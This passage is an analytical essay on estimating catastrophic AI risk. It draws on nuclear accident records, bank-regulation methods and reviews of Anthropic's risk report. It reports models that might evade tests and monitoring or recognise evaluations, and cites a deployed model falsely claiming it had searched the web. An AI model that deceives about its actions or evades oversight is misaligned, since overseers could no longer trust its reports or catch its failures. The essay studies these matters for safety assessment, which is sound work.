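Nuclear power has a long enough record to test a prediction of rare disasters. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. By March 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, so this rate predicts about 0.7 core melts. But cores melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down after one tsunami.

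Whether the prediction failed depends on how one counts:

| Count | Number | Chance of at least this many, if the prediction was right |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out Chernobyl | 2 | 16% |
| Count each accident once | 3 | 4% |
| Count each reactor | 5 | 0.1% |

One reason to leave out Chernobyl is that its Soviet design was quite unlike the American reactors in the 1975 study. The 0.1% is misleading because it treats the three reactors at Fukushima as independent. Counting Fukushima once makes the test fairer but hides how one cause can destroy several reactors. Some counts also include partial melting at older and experimental plants, which brings the total to ten or more.

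People also disagree about whether old accidents are good evidence about reactors that operators have since improved. *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) concluded that the record rules out the industry's predictions with very high confidence, even if safety standards have changed over time. The table suggests a more cautious conclusion, that the 1975 figure looks too low but is hard to reject outright. Predictions for newer designs are far lower, and most of the 14,500 reactor-years came from other designs. Half a century of operating data can therefore cast doubt on an estimate of one in 20,000 but can't confirm one in a million.

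Nuclear engineers could also build their estimate from the measured failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains that this is harder for AI because a neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and an AI system can develop ways to fail that its designers did not foresee. For events without a history, the paper recommends estimating likelihood and severity only within broad bands, such as orders of magnitude.

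### Doubt about the argument itself

A safety case faces two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance, since even someone who knew that the yearly risk was exactly 0.1% could not say whether a disaster would happen next year. The second is that the estimate of 0.1% may rest on a mistake. For example, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as they had predicted.

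Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to combine the two. If A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability of a disaster X is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a developer is 95% sure of the argument in its safety case, which puts the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000, and the risk would be 10% if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.5%, which is about fifty times the figure in the safety case.

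| Confidence in the argument | Risk if it is right | Overall risk, if it is otherwise 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.51% |
| 95% | 1 in a million | 0.50% |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% |

Dividing the argument's own estimate by 100 barely changes the total, while raising confidence in the argument from 95% to 99% cuts the total by almost four-fifths. Doubt about the argument affects a tail measure just as much. If the disaster would kill 1,000 people, the 99% ES is 10 deaths using the argument's estimate alone, but about 510 after including the chance that the argument is wrong.

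Years without a catastrophe are stronger evidence here than the earlier bounds suggest, because a 10% yearly risk would soon produce one. After ten such years, the chance that the argument is wrong falls from 5% to about 1.8%, and the overall risk falls to 0.19%. But if the risk under a mistaken argument were 1%, the same ten years would lower the overall risk only from 0.060% to 0.055%. Both results assume that the system stays the same throughout the decade.

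The 5% and the 10% are guesses, but leaving them out of a safety case in effect sets the first to zero, which is a worse guess. A harder problem is that the formula makes very low risks almost impossible to claim. With a 10% risk under a mistaken argument, an overall risk of one in a million requires more than 99.999% confidence in the argument. Such a demanding requirement seems right while the field is young and developers have little experience of how often their safety arguments turn out to be wrong.

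### A percentile of expert opinion is not a VaR

Safety cases often express uncertainty as a range, such as the 5th to 95th percentile of experts' estimates. The top of this range is not a tail measure, though it resembles one. Suppose a disaster would kill 10,000 people, and a panel gives 50% weight to a yearly chance of 0.01%, 45% to a chance of 0.1%, and 5% to a chance of 5%. These chances correspond to 1, 10 and 500 expected deaths a year, and their weighted average is 0.3%.

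| Quantity | Deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 95th percentile of the panel's expected deaths | 10 |
| Expected deaths, averaged over the panel's views | 30 |
| 99th percentile of the panel's expected deaths | 500 |
| 99% VaR of deaths | 0 |
| 99% ES of deaths | 3,000 |

The percentiles rank opinions about the risk, while VaR and ES rank possible outcomes. If the whole panel agreed on 0.3%, every percentile would be 30, but VaR would still be zero and ES would still be 3,000. The percentiles therefore mainly show how much the panel disagrees. A company that reported the 95th percentile would appear cautious, but its figure of 10 is only a third of the average. Anterola and colleagues' 90th-percentile rule for biological attacks could similarly fail to reflect the views of a small group of very worried experts.

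### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues without a record of catastrophes to draw on that risk is low. One part concerns misalignment, which here means that a model acts in ways a fully informed, reasonable person would object to. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that would get past the safeguards.

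However, the claims that support the conclusion use words such as "low" and "very unlikely" instead of numbers. The argument points to a very low risk, but Anthropic rates the risk "low" to allow for uncertainty. Ord and colleagues recommend this adjustment, but Anthropic makes it in words, so nobody can tell whether moving from "very low" to "low" raises the estimate twofold or fiftyfold.

Multiplying factors also requires care, because one mistake can affect several of them. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade tests and monitoring on purpose. Anthropic accepts, as Mowshowitz notes, that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose harm requires a dangerous tendency, a test that misses it and monitoring that fails to stop it, each with a 10% chance. If the three are independent, the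 risk is 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that the model can evade both tests and monitoring, the risk rises to about 0.6%.

In October, three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report, working only from Anthropic's internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and put less weight on the safeguards and on training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the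 review but did neither.

The absence of worrying findings is weak evidence that the risk is low if the methods might miss a higher risk. They might miss it because models may recognise when they are being tested, a concern METR (2026) raised in a March review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage. Suppose one model in ten is dangerously misaligned, and tests catch 80% of these models and never raise a false alarm. A clean result then leaves a 2.2% chance that the model is dangerous. If the catch rate falls to 30% because models recognise the tests, the chance is 7.2%.

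An argument that risk is low because models have limited abilities also stops holding when those abilities improve. The August report covers models as of 15 July. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's own rating of misalignment risk has also risen. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated it "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Within ten months the rating rose to "low" without any catastrophe in between, so it doesn't depend only on the record of outcomes.

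### What a safety case should claim

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, made a similar complaint about five company frameworks published between 2023 and early 2025. None provided for putting a probability on the total risk, and none properly accounted for tests that miss a dangerous ability. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numbers, even if they are guesses, so that others can criticise them.

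A safety case could meet much of this criticism by making its main claim about harm over a stated period, with doubt about the argument included. For the developer who is 95% sure, the claim would be that the 99% ES of deaths over the next twelve months is at most 510. The case would then list the inputs separately:

- the risk if the argument is right (1 in 10,000)
- the chance that the argument is wrong (5%), with reasons
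- the risk if it is wrong (10%)
- the number of deaths in a disaster (1,000).

A reviewer who thinks the argument has a 20% chance of being wrong can recalculate the ES. The overall risk becomes about 2%, which is above the 1% tail, so the ES reaches its maximum of 1,000 deaths. If single figures seem too precise, the developer can follow Wisakanto and colleagues and give a band. An overall risk between 0.1% and 1% would put the ES between 100 and 1,000 deaths.

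Since the 5% matters more than any other input, an outside reviewer is better placed to set it than the company that wants to release the model. The reviewer could base it partly on how often the company's earlier safety claims proved wrong. For example, Anthropic wrongly believed that its security tests had no internet access.

The safety case must also include the conditions under which it stops applying. Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. For an AI model, the claim would lapse if the company gave the model new tools, removed a safeguard or found that the model could evade monitoring. Some supporting claims, such as the share of attacks a safeguard blocks, concern events frequent enough to count, so the company can test them before any disaster happens.

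## Testing the parts of an AI risk estimate

A company that can't test its forecast of a catastrophe can still test its forecasts of precursors, which are events on the path to catastrophe that happen often enough to count. For misuse, the path has four main links. People attempt an attack, the AI model's safeguards fail to stop them from getting help, the attack succeeds, and it does some amount of harm. The expected harm per year is

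expected harm = N × s × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, s is the share in which safeguards fail, P is the share of those that succeed, and h is the average harm per success. Anterola and colleagues' model of cybercrime has the same form, without a separate link for safeguards.

| Link | Data | How often data arrive | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | Banned accounts, police and security reports | Daily for fraud, years apart for biological attacks | Compare forecast counts with later counts |
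| Safeguard failures (s) | Staged attacks, samples of real use | Thousands of trials on demand | Count failures, as supervisors count VaR exceptions |
| Successes (P) | Simulated attacks, incident reports | Weekly in simulations, less often in reality | Squared error on each forecast probability |
| Harm per success (h) | Insurance claims, incident reports | Often for small losses, almost never for catastrophes | Joint score for VaR and ES, or an e-process |

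### One guess can decide the result

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects 50 attempts a year to attack critical infrastructure with its model's help. Safeguards fail in 1% of attempts, and 1% of the attackers who get help succeed, which gives one success every 200 years. The company has counted about 55 events for each of these three links, which gives each rate to within a factor of 1.25 with 90% confidence. At a failure rate of 1%, seeing 55 failures takes about 5,500 trials. But nobody has seen such an attack succeed, so the number of deaths per success is a guess. The company puts it at 2,000, within a factor of 30 either way, or from 67 to 60,000.

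Multiplying the central figures gives 10 expected deaths a year, or a 99% ES of 1,000. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the product is uncertain by a factor F, where

ln F = √(3 × (ln 1.25)² + (ln 30)²)

This gives F ≈ 31, so expected deaths lie between about 0.3 and 310 a year. Even if the company knew the first three links exactly, F would fall only to 30.

The guess also raises the estimate, because the high values add more to an average than the low values take away. Averaged over all the uncertainty, expected deaths are about 87 a year and the ES is about 8,700. If the company claimed to know the deaths per success to within a factor of 10, with the same central figure, the ES would be about 2,700. The company could therefore cut its reported ES by more than two-thirds by claiming more certainty about the link that nobody can check.

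### Safeguards that fail once in 10,000 tries

Safeguard failures are the easiest part to test, but the result depends on how many times the attacker tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When the researchers took only the model's most likely answer to each request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. An estimate of s therefore has to state how many tries an attacker gets.

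Drawing 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the unsafe version. For example, if half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give those answers, the original's rate of harmful answers is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, innocuous rewording of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

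A model in public use receives far more requests than anyone can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the worst of them with extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. They estimated how likely each test request was to produce the harmful output and extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. Under their rule, if the highest probability is written as 10^(−k), k shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing the output (k = 6) and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (k = 4). The factor is then 1.5, so k should be about 2.7 for the worst request in 10,000 (a chance of about 0.2%) and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000 (about 1.7%).

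Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their extreme-value method used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a lognormal curve to all the requests. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

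The method also assumes that future requests resemble the test requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how the method fails when the two differ. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in real use will contain about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

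One proposed remedy is to train the model until its worst failures follow the forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The training is designed so that a model cannot improve its forecast by becoming more dangerous, but it is unlikely to help with kinds of input that nobody thought to include.

A precise probability can also be the wrong one for a risk estimate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often 12 models produce extremely long answers and, for ten of them, extremely repetitive ones. It splits the rare event into stages. If a tenth of prompts pass a first level of severity, a tenth of those pass a second, and a tenth of those pass a third, the final event has a probability of one in 1,000, although no single stage is rare. As few as 200 evaluations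 were enough. But the paper uses prompts generated from random numbers, and it warns that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Such figures can help a buyer compare two models, but a company can't use them as s in the formula.

### A forecast that OpenAI scored after release

The closest AI counterpart to a bank's backtest is OpenAI's study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as lying about using tools. After the release, the same grader counted them in real conversations. OpenAI describes its predictions for GPT-5.4 as pre-registered. Williams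 and colleagues fixed them before looking at the real counts, but the method included an update made after the release.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Beating the simple forecast that nothing will change is a tougher test. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did so for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but was no better on average. In the comparative backtest that Fissler and colleagues proposed for banks, this result would be neither a pass nor a fail, and the supervisor would investigate further. The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed, beating the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

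The largest error was for replies in which the model used the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 such replies per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimate that without those differences the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Engineers can fix the simulation, but a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would still have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

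Williams and colleagues forecast how often a model misbehaves. They did not forecast incidents or the harm those incidents cause, so their result supports an estimate of s but provides no evidence about the other links.

### Experts' estimates of attacks

Risk modellers rely mostly on expert judgement to estimate the number of attackers and the damage they do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models of cyberattacks built by the research organisation SaferAI, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. The team first used historical data to estimate each link in these models for a world without AI. For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how each link would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The experts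 discussed their answers and estimated again. To cover more scenarios, the team had language models play the experts. The team then repeatedly drew random values from the estimates to produce a distribution of annual damage.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 raised the estimated risk. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1 and a quantity has no fixed upper limit. The simulated experts roughly agreed with the human ones on probabilities, but gave lower quantities and were more confident. A company that replaced its human experts with simulated ones would therefore have reported a lower risk and a narrower range, without evidence that either was right.

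An attack in these models succeeds only if every step does, so small errors in the step probabilities compound. A ten-step attack succeeds 10.7% of the time if each step succeeds 80% of the time, and 19.7% of the time if each succeeds 85% of the time. An error of five percentage points in each step therefore nearly doubles the result. Anterola and colleagues had the same difficulty when their step-by-step estimate was a seventh of the rate in an actual test. Testers can check such estimates in simulated attacks long before any real damage occurs. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and none of the six steps in their method compares the results with later incidents.

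Part of one set of biological forecasts can already be checked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Most of the experts expected those abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But the institute found that o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, already matched a group of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Those experts were wrong by at least five years about that ability, and the 1.5% estimate can't be checked yet. A regulator who had relied on their dates would have kept using the 0.3% figure long after one of the conditions for raising it had been met.

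### Forecast probabilities as a tripwire

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that regulators act on forecasts before anyone demonstrates a dangerous ability. An outside agency would run several AI forecasting systems with read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. These systems would regularly forecast the probability of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months. If the probability rose above a set level, the company would have to pause development until it fell back below that level.

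Each forecast would have to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. Abaluck's example is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people worldwide by 1 June 2029, if OpenAI releases a future model without stronger safeguards and access to that model contributes substantially. It specifies the condition, the severity, the date, the place and the causal role of the model. The company frameworks leave most of these unspecified.

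Such disasters are so rare that forecasts of them are hard to check, so the same systems would also forecast more frequent events, such as smaller security incidents, release dates and test scores. A regulator could check whether the systems forecast these better than humans do. In June 2026, Abaluck found that the best language models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and still less accurate than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. The gap has narrowed since. Systems with inside information might do better, but Abaluck presents this as untested.

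The validation events should include rare ones, because accuracy on events with probabilities near 50% is weak evidence of accuracy at 0.1%. Suppose a system forecasts 500 independent events at 0.1% each. If the forecasts are right, about 0.5 of the events should happen, and the chance of three or more is only 1.4%. If the true probabilities are ten times higher, about five should happen, and the chance of three or more is 88%. With enough companies and enough kinds of minor incident, a regulator could collect 500 such forecasts in a reasonable time.

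Abaluck's design has some weak points. Abaluck suggests taking the highest of several risks as one way to produce a headline figure, but many separate risks could then each stay below the trigger while their combined chance was well above it. A trigger based on the chance of a million deaths is also a VaR limit and shares VaR's main weakness. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide information from the forecasting systems, and Abaluck would use audits and heavy penalties to deter this. Abaluck leaves the trigger level for later work, saying only that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would clearly be too high.

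### When precursors stop being a guide

Even well-tested links can give a poor estimate of catastrophe, because the test conditions may not last. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that cyberattackers constantly adapt to new defences, so models built on past data soon become obsolete. Suppose attackers have ten methods, and safeguards fail 0.5% of the time against nine of them and 30% of the time against the tenth. A test that uses all ten equally finds a failure rate of about 3.5%. Once attackers discover which method works best and switch to it, the rate rises to 30%. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt, which they name as a limitation of their results.

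Attackers' methods can also change faster than the data arrive. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort data from 17 organisations in a month, but who was still heavily involved in the attacks. By November, Anthropic had reported a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. An estimate of attempts per attacker based on the first case would have been out of date within the year. Frequent model releases add to the problem, because staff who find one safeguard failure a week in real use need about a year to count 55.

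Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which can make the measured rates too low.

Multiplying the links can also underestimate the harm when the links share a cause, as it did in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation. Here the cause could be a more capable model, which may attract more attackers, help more of them succeed and let each do more damage. Suppose a new model has a 90% chance of helping attackers a little, which would mean 10 attempts a year, a 1% success rate and 100 deaths per success, and a 10% chance of helping them a lot, which would mean 100 attempts, a 10% success rate and 1,000 deaths per success. Multiplying the averages of the three links gives 69 expected deaths a year. The correct figure is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,009, about fifteen times as high. The three averages are correct, so testing each link separately would not reveal the error. A modeller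 can avoid it by multiplying the links within each level of capability and then averaging the results.

### Is there any basis for the probabilities?

Some critics oppose any use of such numbers in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a personal record of accuracy. Car insurers have past cases, and astronomers can combine theory with data on thousands of small asteroid impacts. For human extinction caused by AI, there is no theory and no reference class, which is a set of similar past events from which to calculate a rate.

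The spread of opinion supports them. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median estimate among superforecasters was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good forecasting record on other questions can't show that someone's AI risk estimates are accurate, because scores barely penalise people who overestimate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows and reports every true probability, and another who also knows them but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of showing that the first is better under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the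 logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

But in this calculation, the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 110,000 questions are enough. Only the 1,100 or so with a true probability below 1% affect the result, so a regulator could ask just those. This means exaggerated forecasts can be detected wherever there are about a thousand comparable rare events to ask about. There are enough for safeguard failures and minor security incidents, but not for extinction, so the objection still holds there.

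Splitting the estimate into parts also answers some of the objection, because some parts have a reference class even when the whole does not. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert judgement and reference classes to convert capability test results into a risk estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects because people can check them. They object to estimates of extinction risk, whereas the thresholds in California and New York start at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Cyberattacks and industrial accidents have caused losses on that scale, so forecasters have at least some past cases to use.

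Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts can't assign a probability to an event nobody has imagined, and that analysts tend to assume the worst past event is the worst possible one. The paper therefore proposes that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would combine the results, publish them and commission the next story. Over time, people would imagine more of the possible events and could at least argue about them.

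American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. The government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, an attack that has never happened. It specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the districts affected, and asked mainly for losses, not the probability of such an attack. Underwriters can estimate losses from property values and medical costs, but they have no similar records for estimating the probability.

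The precedent therefore best supports using the method to estimate harm per success, which was guessed in the infrastructure example. If underwriters could narrow the deaths per success to within a factor of 10, around the same central figure, the company would have evidence for the lower ES, and a reviewer could check it against the written scenario. For probabilities, the method mainly shows what people disagree about. Each detail added to a scenario also makes it less likely but can make it more convincing. Underwriters would have to price a whole family of similar attacks, because the chance of a bomb at one particular street corner is close to zero even if a bomb somewhere is likely.

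## Which lessons from bank regulation carry over to AI

Bank supervisors have spent decades regulating firms that know more about their own risks than anyone else does. How well their methods would work for AI developers depends on six conditions:

- losses recur often enough to count
- the future resembles the past
- harms share a unit
- a buffer can absorb the losses
- the supervisor sees the data and can impose a penalty
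- firms' failures are partly independent.

### How far the conditions hold

Banks have many trading losses to count but few large operational ones, and AI developers can likewise count safeguard failures but not catastrophes. Pooling records would give developers more data sooner. If five companies each record 11 comparable safeguard failures a year, together they have 55 after one year, which would take a single company five years. But a pooled rate is an average across companies, so it could hide one whose safeguards are much worse.

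The future resembles the past more closely for bank loans than for AI misuse. Loan losses depend mainly on the economy, whereas Nagaraj and Lee argue that the main danger for an AI agent is an attacker who studies the controls and changes tactics to defeat them. The contrast is weaker for banks' operational risk, which includes theft and hacking. AI capabilities also change faster than credit conditions. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which adapts the banking rules written after the 2008 crisis to AI, contrasts credit cycles lasting years with AI capability cycles of weeks to quarters. Developers can rely on recent data and retest after every major change, but a shorter period contains fewer events.

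Banks record all their losses in money. AI can cause deaths, thefts and leaks of private data, and Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible exchange rate between these harms. Existing thresholds imply exchange rates anyway. California's law names 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage as alternatives, which implies about $20 million per casualty if the two are equally severe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* pairs thousands of casualties with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or roughly $100 million per casualty. A regulator can avoid choosing a rate by setting separate limits for deaths and dollars. However, a deployment just under both limits would pass, even if most people would think it worse than one that slightly exceeded a single limit.

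A bank reports its exceptions to a supervisor who can raise its capital requirement or bar it from using its risk model, yet some banks still under-reported their risk. AI developers mostly judge themselves against thresholds they wrote. Mehta proposes that two US federal bodies collect reports of AI incidents and dangerous capabilities, but notes that neither can currently require them. Most rules apply only once a company releases a product, but companies often run their most capable models internally first. Mehta would start with standard reports on these internal models, designed not to reveal trade secrets. A public body receiving them could notice, for example, that the same trick for getting past safeguards worked at two companies. But the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot, so companies with something to hide could decline to take part.

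The 2008 crisis showed that bank failures are only partly independent, and firms that share an AI model are even more likely to fail together. A widely used model also attracts attackers. Suppose finding a flaw in a model costs an attacker $1 million, and exploiting it earns $1,000 from each firm that uses the model. The attack loses money if 100 firms use the model but makes $9 million if 10,000 do. Nagaraj and Lee find that firms linked in this way spend too little on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to other firms. This is their main argument for regulating the system as a whole. Using different models could reduce firms' shared exposure but would not remove it, because, as Mehta points out, AI companies also share cloud providers, training data and test suites.

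### Can money absorb the harm?

Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons why bank capital has no counterpart for AI agents. First, the harms have no common unit, so no single reserve can cover them all. Second, safeguards, which take the place of capital in their framework, are not interchangeable. A dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever the loss arises, but a company can't use spare hours of human review to make a payment reversible. Third, a reserve helps only if money can later compensate for the loss. Nobody can recall stolen data once it has spread or bring back the dead, so Nagaraj and Lee conclude that for irreversible harm a company must make the action impossible beforehand.

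They do think that much of the rest of bank risk management transfers. Their comparison includes these entries:

| Bank practice | Counterpart for AI agents | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams to build, control and audit | The same three teams | Yes |
| Inventory of models | Register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reversibility and reach | Yes |
| Independent challenge | Staged attacks by outsiders | Partly, because attackers adapt |
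| Continuous monitoring | Usage data and checks after model updates | Partly, because models may recognise tests |
| Default probability × share lost × exposure | Probability of harmful action × severity × reach | In form, but the factors rise together |
| Reverse stress tests | Working backwards from a catastrophe | Yes, with a larger role |
| Diversification | Using many agents | No, if they share a model |
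| Capital | Safeguards | No |

The argument about capital is convincing for deaths but goes too far for financial losses. Nagaraj and Lee count an irrevocable payment to an outsider as irreversible harm, but the company can still repay the customer from a reserve. Even when money can't undo a harm, it can limit the consequences by supporting bereaved families, rebuilding a hospital's computer systems or paying for vaccines during an outbreak.

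American terrorism insurance shows how compensation can work when losses exceed what private firms can bear. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain that insurers pay claims up to a deductible based on their premiums. If the damage is extreme, the government pays most of the rest. When losses are below a legal threshold, it must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later premiums. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants causes losses of more than $240 billion. An AI scheme could share losses in the same way, but it would affect AI companies' behaviour only if they had to contribute.

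Reserves can also change incentives. Suppose a disaster would cost $2 trillion and has a 0.1% chance per year, but the developer's owners can lose at most the $200 billion their company is worth. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, while the owners' expected loss is $200 million. Now suppose a regulator requires a reserve proportional to estimated risk, which for this company is $20 billion. Tying up that money costs 5%, or $1 billion, a year. Halving the risk would save the company $500 million a year, but so would halving the estimate without changing the risk. The same incentive led weak banks to under-report their risk, and a supervisor of AI developers would have no count of exceptions to reveal the under-reporting.

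Mehta keeps the idea of a buffer but replaces the money with safety measures. Riskier deployments would need more testing, more outside audits, stricter isolation from networks and slower release. The size of the buffer would depend partly on a measure called effective compute-at-risk:

compute-at-risk = C × A × R

where C is the computation used to train the model, and A and R score its autonomy and its reach from 0 to 1. A model trained with 10^26 operations, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, would score 4 × 10^25. The buffer would be larger if a model behaved inconsistently under attack or had received little expert testing. An hour of testing with full access to the model would count five times as much as an hour through its public interface.

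These buffers avoid the objection about irreversible harm because they act before the harm happens. But the measure has a flaw for system-wide supervision, because Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. If every company's model doubled its reach, every R would stay the same, although the public's exposure had doubled. Mehta would also tighten controls when dangerous-capability tests and benchmark trends show capabilities advancing quickly across the industry. That would detect some of this growth, but scoring autonomy and reach on fixed scales would detect it directly.

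Mehta also accepts that AI has no accounts from which to verify a safety buffer, no investors continuously repricing a company's safety and no lender of last resort. Central banks can lend to a bank whose buffer fails, but nobody has a comparable remedy for a misaligned system that has spread. Mehta therefore treats the measures as something to test in pilot exercises, and acknowledges that ratios and tiers could give false assurance.

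### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

A stress test avoids the hardest part of tail estimation, because the supervisor chooses a severe scenario without having to say how likely it is. The models used to project losses in that scenario may be wrong, but nobody has to estimate a once-in-a-century loss from a few years of data. The Federal Reserve (2026) assumed that unemployment would rise to 10%, and that share prices would fall by 58% and commercial property prices by 39%. It projected that 32 large banks would lose nearly $708 billion in total and that their combined main capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, still far above the 4.5% minimum.

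Carpenter and colleagues propose an AI version of the US Treasury's yearly terrorism exercise for insurers. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centres in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. The scenario specifies the crash site and how long the cloud service is down. The Treasury has run 11 of these exercises, and the programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. An AI version could also test the developers. For example, a supervisor could stage the theft of a model and measure how long the company took to notice and to cut off the thief's access.

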